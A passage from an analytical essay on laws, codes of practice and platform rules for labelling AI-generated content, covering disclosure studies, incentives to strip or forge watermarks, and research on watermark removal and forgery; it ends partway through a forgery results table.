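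The editorial exemption covers only the deployer's visible disclosure. The provider still has to mark the text, so a newspaper may lawfully publish an unlabelled article in which a detector finds an AI watermark. Someone who wanted to embarrass the newspaper could quote the detector's result accurately and present it as proof of concealment.

### What the European code asks of AI companies

Article 50 requires in general terms that marks be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026), by the independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, turns these requirements into specific measures. Companies that sign it must mark most pictures, recordings and videos with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark,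 and very short text is exempt from that. Removing the metadata from a signatory's picture should therefore leave the watermark in place.

The code is voluntary, but signing has a legal benefit. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it. Companies that have not signed must show that their own methods are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually. Authorities may also reduce a fine for a company that has followed the code.

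The European Commission's (2026) list, last updated on 18 November 2026, has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Midjourney, whose images carried no manifest when Katz described the field in August, is not on the list. It can comply by other means, but an authority would have to examine those separately.

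Under Measure 1.2 of the code, signatories promise to keep existing metadata marks when a user feeds a marked item into their system, as far as this is technically feasible and open standards let the system recognise the marks. For example, a signatory's editor should not silently remove the manifest from an uploaded picture. The promise doesn't apply to good-faith processing that has to replace metadata to keep it accurate, or to security audits and research.

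The same measure requires signatories to forbid, in their terms of use or documentation, the deliberate removal of metadata marks and tampering with them. Providers of open-source systems need only alert users to this as good practice. The ban is contractual, so a company can close the account of a user who breaks it, but the user doesn't owe a fine under the AI Act for that breach. Someone who only downloads the picture from a website may never have agreed to the terms. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that signatories cannot guarantee compliance downstream. The wording covers metadata but not watermarks, so a user who weakens a watermark may not be in breach.

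Signatories also promise not to sell, offer or promote tools whose purpose is to get around machine-readable marks, and this wording does cover watermarks. The promise binds only the companies that signed, so it doesn't stop a small firm that hasn't signed from selling a removal service. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary image editor that happens to discard metadata either, because removing marks isn't the editor's purpose.

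Measure 3.3 of the code requires signatories to test their marks against ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, translation, or printing a picture and scanning it again. They must also test against deliberate attacks, including copying (or transplanting), removal, regeneration and modification. Signatories must measure whether their system can detect tampering with a mark meant to misrepresent where an item came from.

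This requirement is important because a watermark built to resist removal is easier to fake, and a company that must test for copying as well as removal has to report that weakness. The code sets no maximum rate of successful copying. Each signatory decides which attacks are plausible and uses internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and it doesn't have to use outside testers. A signatory whose watermark proves easy to copy isn't automatically in breach, because the duty covers only what is technically feasible.

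The code may also make watermarks easier to copy. Signatories must offer a free detector and open it to the general public where the public may see the content. Young and colleagues warned that attackers can learn about a watermark from a public detector's results. Bontcheva and colleagues recommend limits on how often one person can query a detector. They also allow companies to restrict watermark detection to verified experts, but only for plain text, so attackers can still use the public detectors for pictures and recordings.

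People can ask for a detector's result as a digitally signed file containing a hash of the item, an identifier for the detector and a time-stamp. The file can serve as a protection label for its holder. A photographer accused of using AI could produce a signed result showing that a company's detector found no mark in the picture. An accuser could produce one showing that the detector did find a mark, using a copy into which somebody had transplanted a watermark. The hash shows which copy the detector examined, but not how the watermark got there.

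### California puts the duty on companies

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and amended it with AB 853 in 2025. The Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) (the title's date is a day early), the chairs of the group that wrote the European marking rules credit the California law with helping them.

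SB 1000, which Becker wrote, changed the Act again when it became law on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. It also narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment and rewrote the duties on detection, provenance data and licensees. The outline of the Act comes from the two earlier laws, but some of their details have changed.

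The version of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* in force just before SB 1000 requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in every picture, video or recording that their system creates. They must also offer users a visible disclosure, which users may decline. The rule does not cover text. A California user can therefore lawfully get an AI image without a visible label, whereas a European business that publishes the same image as a deep fake must label it visibly.

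The section requires the hidden disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. It does not require the disclosure to be difficult to copy or imitate. A provider could therefore comply by using a very persistent watermark that a rival can transplant into a genuine photograph. The European code is stricter on this point, although its test is weak.

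A provider that licenses its system to another company must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Public lawyers can seek a court order and their legal costs against a licensee that keeps using it. These provisions come closest to punishing the removal of labels, but they apply to companies that alter the generator, not to a person who strips the label from one picture.

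The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extends the duties to others in stages. From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data and show users what they find. To the extent technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip this data. Websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required disclosures. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must by default embed a hidden disclosure of the maker, the device and the time.

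If the ban on stripping leads large platforms to stop discarding labels, a missing label will be slightly stronger evidence of tampering, and anyone who wants a label gone will have to remove it deliberately. The size of this effect depends on what "knowingly" means in the ban. A platform whose software has always discarded metadata may argue that nobody decided to strip anything, though that defence weakens once someone has told the company what its software does.

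AB 853 requires camera makers to supply the signature by default, which will produce protection labels on a large scale. The law has no rule about misusing these labels, so it doesn't penalise an owner who points the camera at a deepfake on a screen.

The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to recover $5,000 per violation. Each day that a provider, large platform or device maker is in breach counts as a separate violation. A company that breaches one duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million, which is a large sum for a start-up but negligible for the biggest AI companies. The Act imposes no labelling duty on ordinary users, so a user who removes or fakes a hidden disclosure owes nothing under it.

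### China bans forging as well as deleting

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, prohibit any organisation or person from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the required labels, or providing tools or services that help others do so. The same article forbids harming other people's lawful rights and interests through improper labelling. That rule could apply to someone who puts a false AI label on a rival photographer's real picture.

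The Measures also assign duties to generators, users and platforms. Companies that generate content add visible labels where it might mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Users who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then check the metadata and tell viewers that an item is AI-generated if they find a label, possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and suspected of being AI-generated if neither applies but they detect signs of AI. An item whose hidden label has been deleted may therefore still get a "suspected" notice. An opponent could also copy a hidden label onto a genuine item, and a platform that found it would show the strongest of the three notices.

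A company may provide content without the visible label if a user requests it, but it must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record for at least six months. The Measures set no fines of their own, so authorities apply penalties from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and online services. Someone who removes a label carelessly has a defence, because the Measures prohibit removing labels "maliciously".

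India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently, embed lasting metadata where technically feasible, and must not let users remove the label or the metadata. The largest social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. A platform that doesn't comply risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. Platforms therefore have a reason to label uploads as synthetic when in doubt, which raises the risk of false AI labels on genuine recordings.

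South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies its transparency duties to businesses that supply AI products and services, not to people who use them to make content. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it collects fines. For a large company, the commercial effect of labeling its output probably matters more than the fine.

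### Laws under which a label protects

In the United States, Washington State's 2023 law on synthetic media in election advertising lets a candidate sue over a deceptive deepfake, but the sponsor has a defence if the advertisement discloses the manipulation. The disclosure can make the advertisement less persuasive, so a sponsor who wants to persuade voters and avoid liability will choose the least noticeable one that qualifies. This is why such laws often prescribe the disclosure's size and duration. Detailed requirements also carry legal risk. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2839, a California law on election deepfakes, for violating free speech.

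Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act protects another kind of label, "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the title and the terms of use attached to a work. It forbids removing this information without permission when the remover knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. It also forbids knowingly supplying false information to help or hide infringement. Courts can award $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. A manifest that names a photographer as the author probably qualifies, so a person who strips it to sell unlicensed copies could have to pay these damages.

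Section 1202 covers only tampering linked to copyright infringement, which leaves out much of the tampering that provenance labels are likely to face. A factory owner who wants the signature removed from a signed photograph of a waste pipe is trying to discredit the picture, not to copy it unlawfully. An "AI-generated" tag isn't among the kinds of information the section lists, and a picture made entirely by AI has no copyright to infringe. The section therefore protects a photographer's credit line much better than it protects an AI label.

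The COPIED Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would narrow this gap. It would forbid knowingly removing, altering or disabling provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, whether or not anyone infringed a copyright. It targets people who damage an existing label, and applies less clearly to someone who attaches a genuine AI label to a stranger's photograph. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

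### AI origin and copyright

An AI label can also affect whether someone owns a work. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, and lets them claim only what a human contributed. The owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it.

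These rules give both sides in a copyright dispute an interest in labels. An illustrator who generated most of a picture gains by removing the manifest before registering the picture as hand-made. A company that copied a picture the illustrator drew by hand gains if a detector finds an AI watermark in it, because the company can then attack the registration. The whole copyright claim is at stake, and it may be worth far more than any labelling fine.

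In the EU, putting a label or icon on a deep fake does not by itself affect whether copyright protects it, according to the European Commission. Courts decide that under ordinary copyright law by assessing human creativity. An AI label may still be useful evidence of how someone made the work, so some incentive to remove it remains, though a weaker one than in the United States.

### Platforms that tie labels to income

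Platforms can act faster than regulators. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic content that they made or altered with AI. It warns that if they repeatedly fail to do so, it may remove the content or remove them from its Partner Programme, which shares advertising income. YouTube also says that disclosure does not reduce a creator's audience or income. Creators who believe this have little to gain by hiding AI use and could be penalised for it.

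X adopted a narrower and harsher rule in March 2026. Users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so lose their share of X's creator revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. A creator who earns €800 a month would lose about €2,400 the first time. If leaving off the label brings in €200 at no cost, concealment loses money on average once the chance of suspension exceeds about 8%. For a second offence the loss includes all future income from the scheme, so a much smaller chance would be enough to make concealment unprofitable.

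X said it would identify such videos partly from metadata and other signals left by AI tools, and partly from Community Notes, the corrections that its users write and rate. Someone who removes the metadata can therefore still be caught through Community Notes. A person who films a real war may lose income without having broken the rule if an opponent circulates a copy with an AI mark and persuades enough users that the footage is synthetic.

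The table compares whom the main labelling laws and platform rules punish. Laws on fraud, defamation or unfair competition may also apply, but the table leaves them out.

| Regime | Who must label | Consequence of a missing label | Does it punish removal? | Does it punish false labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark output; professional users disclose deep fakes and some text | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the lower figure as the cap for small firms | Not as a separate offence | No |
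| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Harder to demonstrate compliance with the Act | Signatories' terms of use must ban removing metadata marks | Signatories must test for copied marks; no penalty for the copier |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers; large platforms from 2027; device makers from 2028 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from 2027; users face no penalty | No |
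| China's 2025 Measures | AI services, platforms and users who post | Penalties under existing laws | Yes, if malicious, along with supplying tools | Yes, for malicious forgery and for harmful improper labelling |
| India's 2026 rules | AI tools and platforms | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts | Services must not allow it | Not directly; the largest platforms must check users' declarations |
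| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Fine of up to 30 million won, after a grace period | No | No |
| Washington State election law | Nobody, but a disclosure is a defence | The depicted candidate can sue | Not separately | Not separately |
| US Copyright Act, section 1202 | Nobody | None | Yes, if it helps or hides infringement | Yes, if meant to help or hide infringement |
| COPIED Act (bill) | Nobody directly | None | Yes, if it furthers a deceptive commercial practice | Only where it involves altering or tampering with existing information |
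| X revenue-sharing rule | Users who post AI video of armed conflict | 90-day loss of revenue share, then permanent | Only as a missing label | No |

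## Why people remove AI labels

The prediction that people will remove a liability label depends on the label harming them. Labelling laws seldom fine individuals, so for most people who post pictures or text, the harm has to come from how customers, clients and audiences react. Researchers have measured these reactions in clicks, purchases and ratings, and have found losses ranging from none to nearly half of sales.

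### Clicks and sales

Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared advertisements designed by human experts, advertisements made from scratch by generative AI, and expert designs modified by AI. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the advertisements AI made from scratch had a click-through rate (the share of viewings that lead to a click) up to 19% higher than the experts' designs, while AI modifications brought no significant gain. Telling viewers that AI had made an advertisement cut its click-through rate by 31.5%. The field test covered 105,999 viewings of Google display advertisements, according to Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a vendor's blog post.

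Suppose a human-made advertisement gets 100 clicks and both effects hold at full strength. An AI-made version would then get 119 clicks if the advertiser didn't disclose the use of AI, and about 82 if they did. Concealing AI use would bring 46% more clicks than disclosing it, and an advertiser who planned to disclose would get more clicks from a human-made ad.

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* summarises eight other studies, some with data from Meta, in which viewers took the disclosure as a sign of low effort and a poor product. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points, and by more for handmade goods. The fall cannot be that large in ordinary display advertising, because the average click-through rate there is only about 0.7%, judging by the more than 16 billion ad views and 116 million clicks in *AI Disguise*.

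*AI Disguise* also found that AI-made images drew more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look like AI. Obviously synthetic pictures face the penalty with or without a label, so removing the label helps most with pictures that nobody would otherwise suspect.

MediaScience, a research firm, found that AI labels caused no loss in ad metrics. It showed video advertisements to 900 people in the United States and compared four label designs, from a three-second caption to a permanent icon, with an unlabelled version. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics* notes that MediaScience ran the study with its own AI video platform, a product that would benefit from this result. If the firm split its viewers evenly, each version had about 180, too few to detect a small loss. The advertising industry also has an interest in the opposite finding. MediaPost's *IAB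 AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third* reports that the IAB, a trade body, cites the 31.5% drop in clickthroughs to argue that advertisers should disclose AI use only where it could mislead consumers.

The largest experiment on purchases had less predictable results. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with an online car marketplace in Asia to randomly assign 152,634 shoppers to seven versions of its product pages between November 2024 and August 2025. One version had no summary of customer reviews. The other six had a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, with a "Human Editor-Generated" label, an "AI-Generated" label or no source given.

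| Summary shown | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, AI label | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 1,768 | 87 |

The groups were of similar size, so the counts are roughly comparable. On the balanced summaries, the AI label raised appointments by almost a quarter and cut purchases by almost half. Choi and colleagues suggest that both changes occurred because shoppers believed AI had read every review. That would have made the strengths seem worth investigating, but the weaknesses seem too well established to accept in a purchase of about $62,000. The purchase counts are small, though the difference is statistically significant.

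At that average price, the label cost about $30 in sales for each car a shopper looked at, which gives the marketplace a strong motive to drop it. The marketplace could also keep the label and recover the sales by listing only strengths, since the AI label did no measurable harm on summaries of that kind. Shoppers would then see an accurate label on a summary that leaves out weaknesses.

Platforms can unintentionally reduce creators' pay for labelled videos. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* points out that platforms distribute rewards by watch time, clicks and shares. If a label makes viewers less likely to click, the ranking system will show the video to fewer people, even though no rule penalises the label. Researchers have not yet measured how much creators' pay falls as a result.

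### Accurate and human-made work

Labels also lower people's opinion of work that is accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports a mid-2024 experiment on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income, and about half saw a closing line that attributed the article to ChatGPT. Readers who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. They were also less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much.

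People who had first read a short explanation of generative AI marked the labelled article down less. This penalty may therefore shrink as people get used to AI. It may already be small for campaigners, since labelled policy messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

Other experiments found larger or more persistent effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. It also describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the caption read "AI-generated". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which labels reduced trust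 even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. It also describes a comparison of ten label designs that found no effect on engagement, so lower trust does not always change what people do.

How much an AI label lowers trust depends on what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles that people had written. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, which the researchers named the Replicant Effect. Removing a label should therefore help most in a mixed market, such as a bookshop or a photography site, and help little in a feed that everyone knows to be synthetic.

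### Counting missing labels

If labels reduce clicks and trust, some people who post AI-made content are probably removing them. Audits of social networks find many AI-made posts without labels, but they can't show how many of those posts had a label that someone removed. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts annotate 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified carried a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

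The researchers also made content with ten popular AI tools and uploaded items that still carried standard provenance signals. The platforms labelled 61% of these uploads and left 39% unlabelled, although nobody had tried to hide the content's origin. They also commonly stripped the signals afterwards. A poster who wants to avoid a label on these platforms has a good chance of doing so without altering the file.

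Not declaring AI use is also easier than removing a label. An August 2025 audit of automated TikTok accounts, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that the accounts' owners had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok itself had labelled 1%. When labelling relies this heavily on owners, those who fear losing viewers can leave the label off. None of these audits compares creators who lose money through a label with creators who lose nothing, as testing the prediction would require. Two public disputes show more clearly how people react when their work is labelled.

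### Photographers and "Made with AI"

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures posted to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its systems looked for metadata that AI tools and editing programs write into files, including C2PA manifests. Some of Adobe Photoshop's retouching tools had begun to use generative AI, and they wrote that metadata whether a photographer replaced the whole sky or removed a speck of dust.

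Photographers soon found the notice on pictures they had taken themselves. Pete Souza, a former chief White House photographer, found it on his photograph of a basketball game and suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. The photography site PetaPixel tested the system and found that removing a tiny blemish with Photoshop's generative tool was enough to trigger the notice. Photographers objected that "made with" implied that AI had created the picture, and viewers would take a retouched photograph for a fabrication.

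Meta relented in stages. On 1 July 2024 it changed the label's wording to "AI info" and acknowledged that its labels had not always matched people's expectations. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that had only been edited with AI, but kept it in plain view on pictures that AI had generated.

No law or platform rule penalised these photographers, but they looked for ways to avoid the label because they feared for their reputations. A photographer could give up Adobe's generative tools, or post a copy without the metadata that Meta's systems needed to apply the label. The public protest had a wider effect than either, because it made Meta hide the label on all edited pictures, including any in which someone had used AI to add a person who was never there.

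### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed the European code of practice in July 2026 and announced in August that Claude would watermark its text. A language model writes one word at a time, and several choices for the next word are often about equally good. A random number normally determines which one the model uses, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead, so anyone with the key can later test whether a passage fits the pattern.

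*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic added the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to Europe. The watermark does not identify the user or the conversation, and Anthropic's internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Anthropic also cited a trial by Google DeepMind, which developed the method. Users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers were statistically indistinguishable.

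Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", because Claude may only have translated, summarised or proofread someone else's text. The detector can't distinguish a passage Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that even proofreading might trigger a detection. Anthropic said two days later that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the detector to pick up, but a translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word.

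In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) objects as a writer that it is unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity or meaning to embed hidden clues. His objection would be decisive if the watermark made Claude choose worse words, but Anthropic says it does not, because an ordinary random draw could have picked the same word from the same candidates.

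Other users feared being misjudged. Law professor Lilian Edwards's *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (CREATe, 2026) describes small-business owners who worried that a detection would make them look like sellers of wholly AI-generated text, and fiction writers who thought it could ruin their reputations. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that other users admitted they did not want clients or schools that expected human work to detect AI in it.

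Tools for removing Anthropic's AI watermark appeared within days. The most popular was a free project by a Paris-based entrepreneur on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had more than 4,500 stars, a rough measure of interest, by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. The project's developer said he supported attribution but objected that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", marking a text whether Claude wrote it or helped to edit it.

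This rush was a reaction to expected consequences, since it happened before the mark could have harmed most users. On 14 August, Anthropic still described the watermark as a feature of future models and had not released a detector. In December, its help page still listed the detector as a private preview for bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and for selected businesses. A university might have had access, but a freelance writer's client normally would not.

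The reaction was also smaller than it appeared. Many people on X announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, but Anthropic told *Business Insider* that cancellations had not increased. Starring a project on GitHub takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone used the tool. The episode is good evidence that people quickly want to remove a label that has consequences, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them do so.

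### How well watermarks survive

The cost of removal, c, depends on how much effort it takes to defeat a detector and how much the item's quality suffers. Researchers have repeatedly defeated image watermarks with little damage to the picture. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes an attack that hides a picture's watermark from its detector through changes the eye can't see. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, who developed the attack, tested it on seven watermarking schemes. Even the detector for the most resistant scheme recognised only 43% of the attacked pictures. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality.

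Skilled researchers achieved these results on test sets, and their success rates differed between schemes. A 57% chance of removing the mark, the rate for the most resistant scheme, may be enough for a fraudster who needs one clean picture. A business that processes 1,000 pictures protected by that scheme would still leave about 430 marked, and it won't know which ones without access to the detector.

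Text is harder to protect because people edit it all the time, and a short passage offers few choices of word. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and finds the mark sparser in factual passages and computer code, where often only one word will do. Longer passages are easier to detect. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested a different text watermark in 2023. After people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, the detector needed an average of about 800 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 600 words, to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. On that evidence, a detector could still find the watermark in a paraphrased essay, but probably not in a paraphrased product description.

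The removal tools for Claude came with no comparable figures. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody could verify claims about them without a detector, and that most of them did not change the word choices that carry the mark. The developer of the most popular tool admitted at the time that it could not change those word choices. A later version tries to, with no guarantee of success.

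There is less evidence of a paid market for removing labels. SC Media mentions established services that help customers evade AI detectors, and Security Arsenal's *Claude AI Watermark Removers Flood the Web* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes some of them as paid. These services already had customers because schools and employers used other kinds of AI detector. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that offered to erase the visible logo from videos made with OpenAI's generator, and the three that its reporters tested all worked.

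These sources show that people offer removal services, but not how much they sell, since none gives prices, customer numbers or revenue. Buyers can see whether a logo is gone from a video, but they can't check whether a hidden watermark is gone from text, so a seller can charge for a service that does nothing.

### Removing a label to protect a source

Some people have good reasons to remove provenance data from authentic material. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes an invented but realistic case from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. By default, the software attaches the name, email address and country she entered at installation to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has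 never opened.

She then films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. The clip still carries a label with her name. AI had no part in the clip, and the label that was supposed to vouch for her work now endangers her. If she had known it was there, removing it would have been the responsible thing to do.

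WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and took part in the work on the European code, so its warning carries more weight than one from an opponent of labelling. It considers journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers the people most at risk. It also warns that a government could, without any change to the C2PA standard, require journalists to register their identity before their work may carry verified credentials. Even checking a label can create a record of what the viewer was looking at.

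Removing the manifest protects the filmmaker, but it also discards the best technical evidence for her footage, so the managers can more easily call the clip a fake. Software that left out personal details by default would avoid this choice, because the manifest could still show which program had exported the file and that nobody had changed it since. The danger is specific to labels that name people. Claude's watermark carries no identifying information, so a person who erases it cannot claim to be hiding a source's identity.

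People can have honest reasons other than privacy for removing a label. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, mentions people who write in a second language and some disabled people, who use AI to take part on equal terms. A Portuguese engineer who drafts a report in her own language and has Claude translate it will submit a fully watermarked text containing only her own ideas. If her client treats the watermark as proof that she did no work, she has a reason to remove it, and removing it deceives nobody about who did the engineering.

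### Honest users and determined evaders

Edwards doubts that labelling duties are worthwhile. She expects ordinary people to go along with automatic labels while "the unscrupulous will evade them" and others switch to services without labels. Masnick agrees that labels mainly burden people who use AI properly, and adds that anyone hostile to all AI use can use the mark against them. He notes that Anthropic marks translated and corrected text although the European code doesn't require it.

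Researchers can remove most image watermarks, and the first tools for removing the mark from Claude's text appeared within days. A propagandist or professional fraudster can also use an open-source model that adds no mark. OpenAI's marking efforts in August focused on images and audio, so a user who wanted unmarked text could switch providers until other companies followed Anthropic in marking text.

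Most people who misuse AI output aren't determined to hide its origin. A student who asks Claude for an essay at midnight, or a seller who generates 50 product pictures, is trying to save time and is unlikely to spend it learning to remove a mark. Automatic marks also reach people who would never have declared their use of AI. The TikTok audit shows how little automatic labelling platforms were doing in 2025, when disclosure depended in practice on honest creators. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that by 2026 all four platforms applied labels automatically and accounted for a larger share of labels than in earlier audits. When software applies the labels, creators gain less by not disclosing their use of AI.

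A made-up example illustrates both arguments. Suppose that, of 1,000 essays, Claude wrote 100 against the rules and translated another 60 with permission from students' own work. If 20 of the 100 cheats remove the label, nobody else tries to, and the detector finds every remaining label, it flags 140 essays, 80 by cheats and 60 by students who followed the rules. The label catches most of the cheats, as its defenders expect, but 43% of the students it flags have done nothing wrong, as its critics fear.

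If a reliable one-click remover became available, many of the 80 careless cheats would use it, but so would some of the 60 honest translators, who have as much to lose from an accusation. At present, only people in the private preview can confirm that a remover has worked, and this uncertainty still discourages some removal. Opening the detector to the public would help honest writers find out what a client might see, but it would also let evaders keep testing their work until it passed.

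Honest people would have less reason to remove a more informative label. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes marking AI text but warns that people need a shared understanding of what a mark means. Masnick favours a scale from one to five for how much AI contributed. A signed manifest can record whether editing software removed dust from a picture or generated the whole picture, and Meta used that distinction in the second revision of its notice. A text watermark can't show whether AI edited a text or wrote all of it.

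## False AI labels on content no AI made

A false AI label on authentic content could help a councillor filmed taking a bribe, a photographer competing with a rival for a commission, or anyone who wants a war reporter to lose income under X's rule on AI videos of armed conflict.

The target may also be an AI company. If someone puts a company's watermark on a violent picture that its system never made, the detector will link the picture to the company, and people may conclude that its safety filters failed. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaSeal* that forgery threatens AI companies and digital artists more than removal does, because removing a mark only makes a picture untraceable. That fits the companies' interests, but an investigator tracing a deepfake would worry more about removal.

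A watermark planted on genuine content can discredit it only if somebody checks for the mark and believes the result. Such checks have become easier. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes a feature that lets anyone upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made it. OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026 and also offers a checker. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, which spread while he was largely out of public view after going into hospital in June 2026. The SynthID mark survived screenshots and reposting and exposed the hoax. If the picture had been a genuine photograph with a transplanted mark, the same check would have discredited it.

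### Why a watermark can work on the wrong picture

Many watermarking schemes hide a pattern that doesn't depend on the image's content, so the detector gives the same result on any image that contains it. Such watermarks have no equivalent of the hash that ties a C2PA manifest to one file.

If a company adds the same watermark pattern to every picture, an outsider with enough marked pictures can isolate it, because only the pattern stays the same. Varying the pattern for each picture prevents this, but a pattern can still be transplanted from one picture to another unless the detector also tests whether it suits the picture. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, found this weakness in Video Seal, a watermark from Meta, where most of the researchers also work. Video Seal adapts its pattern to each picture,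 but its detector largely ignores the picture.

Other watermarks are added while a picture is being generated. Many image generators start with random noise and refine it into a picture, and a company can hide its mark in that starting noise. To check a picture, the detector estimates the noise it came from. The estimate requires no secret, so an outsider can recover roughly the same noise and reuse it, copying the mark without being able to read it. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) shows that this is possible even with "undetectable" watermarks, for which there is a mathematical proof that nobody without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

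### What forgers achieved in tests

Souček and colleagues assumed a forger who has one marked picture, but no unmarked copy of it and no access to the watermarking system or its detector. They transferred marks from 100 pictures to 100 others and measured what share of the hidden message's bits the official decoder still read correctly. Guessing would get half of the bits right. For comparison, they tested an older method that needs 100 marked pictures with the same message.

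| Watermark | Bits read correctly, forger with one marked picture | Bits read correctly, forger with 100 marked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% |
| Video Seal | 83% | 59% |
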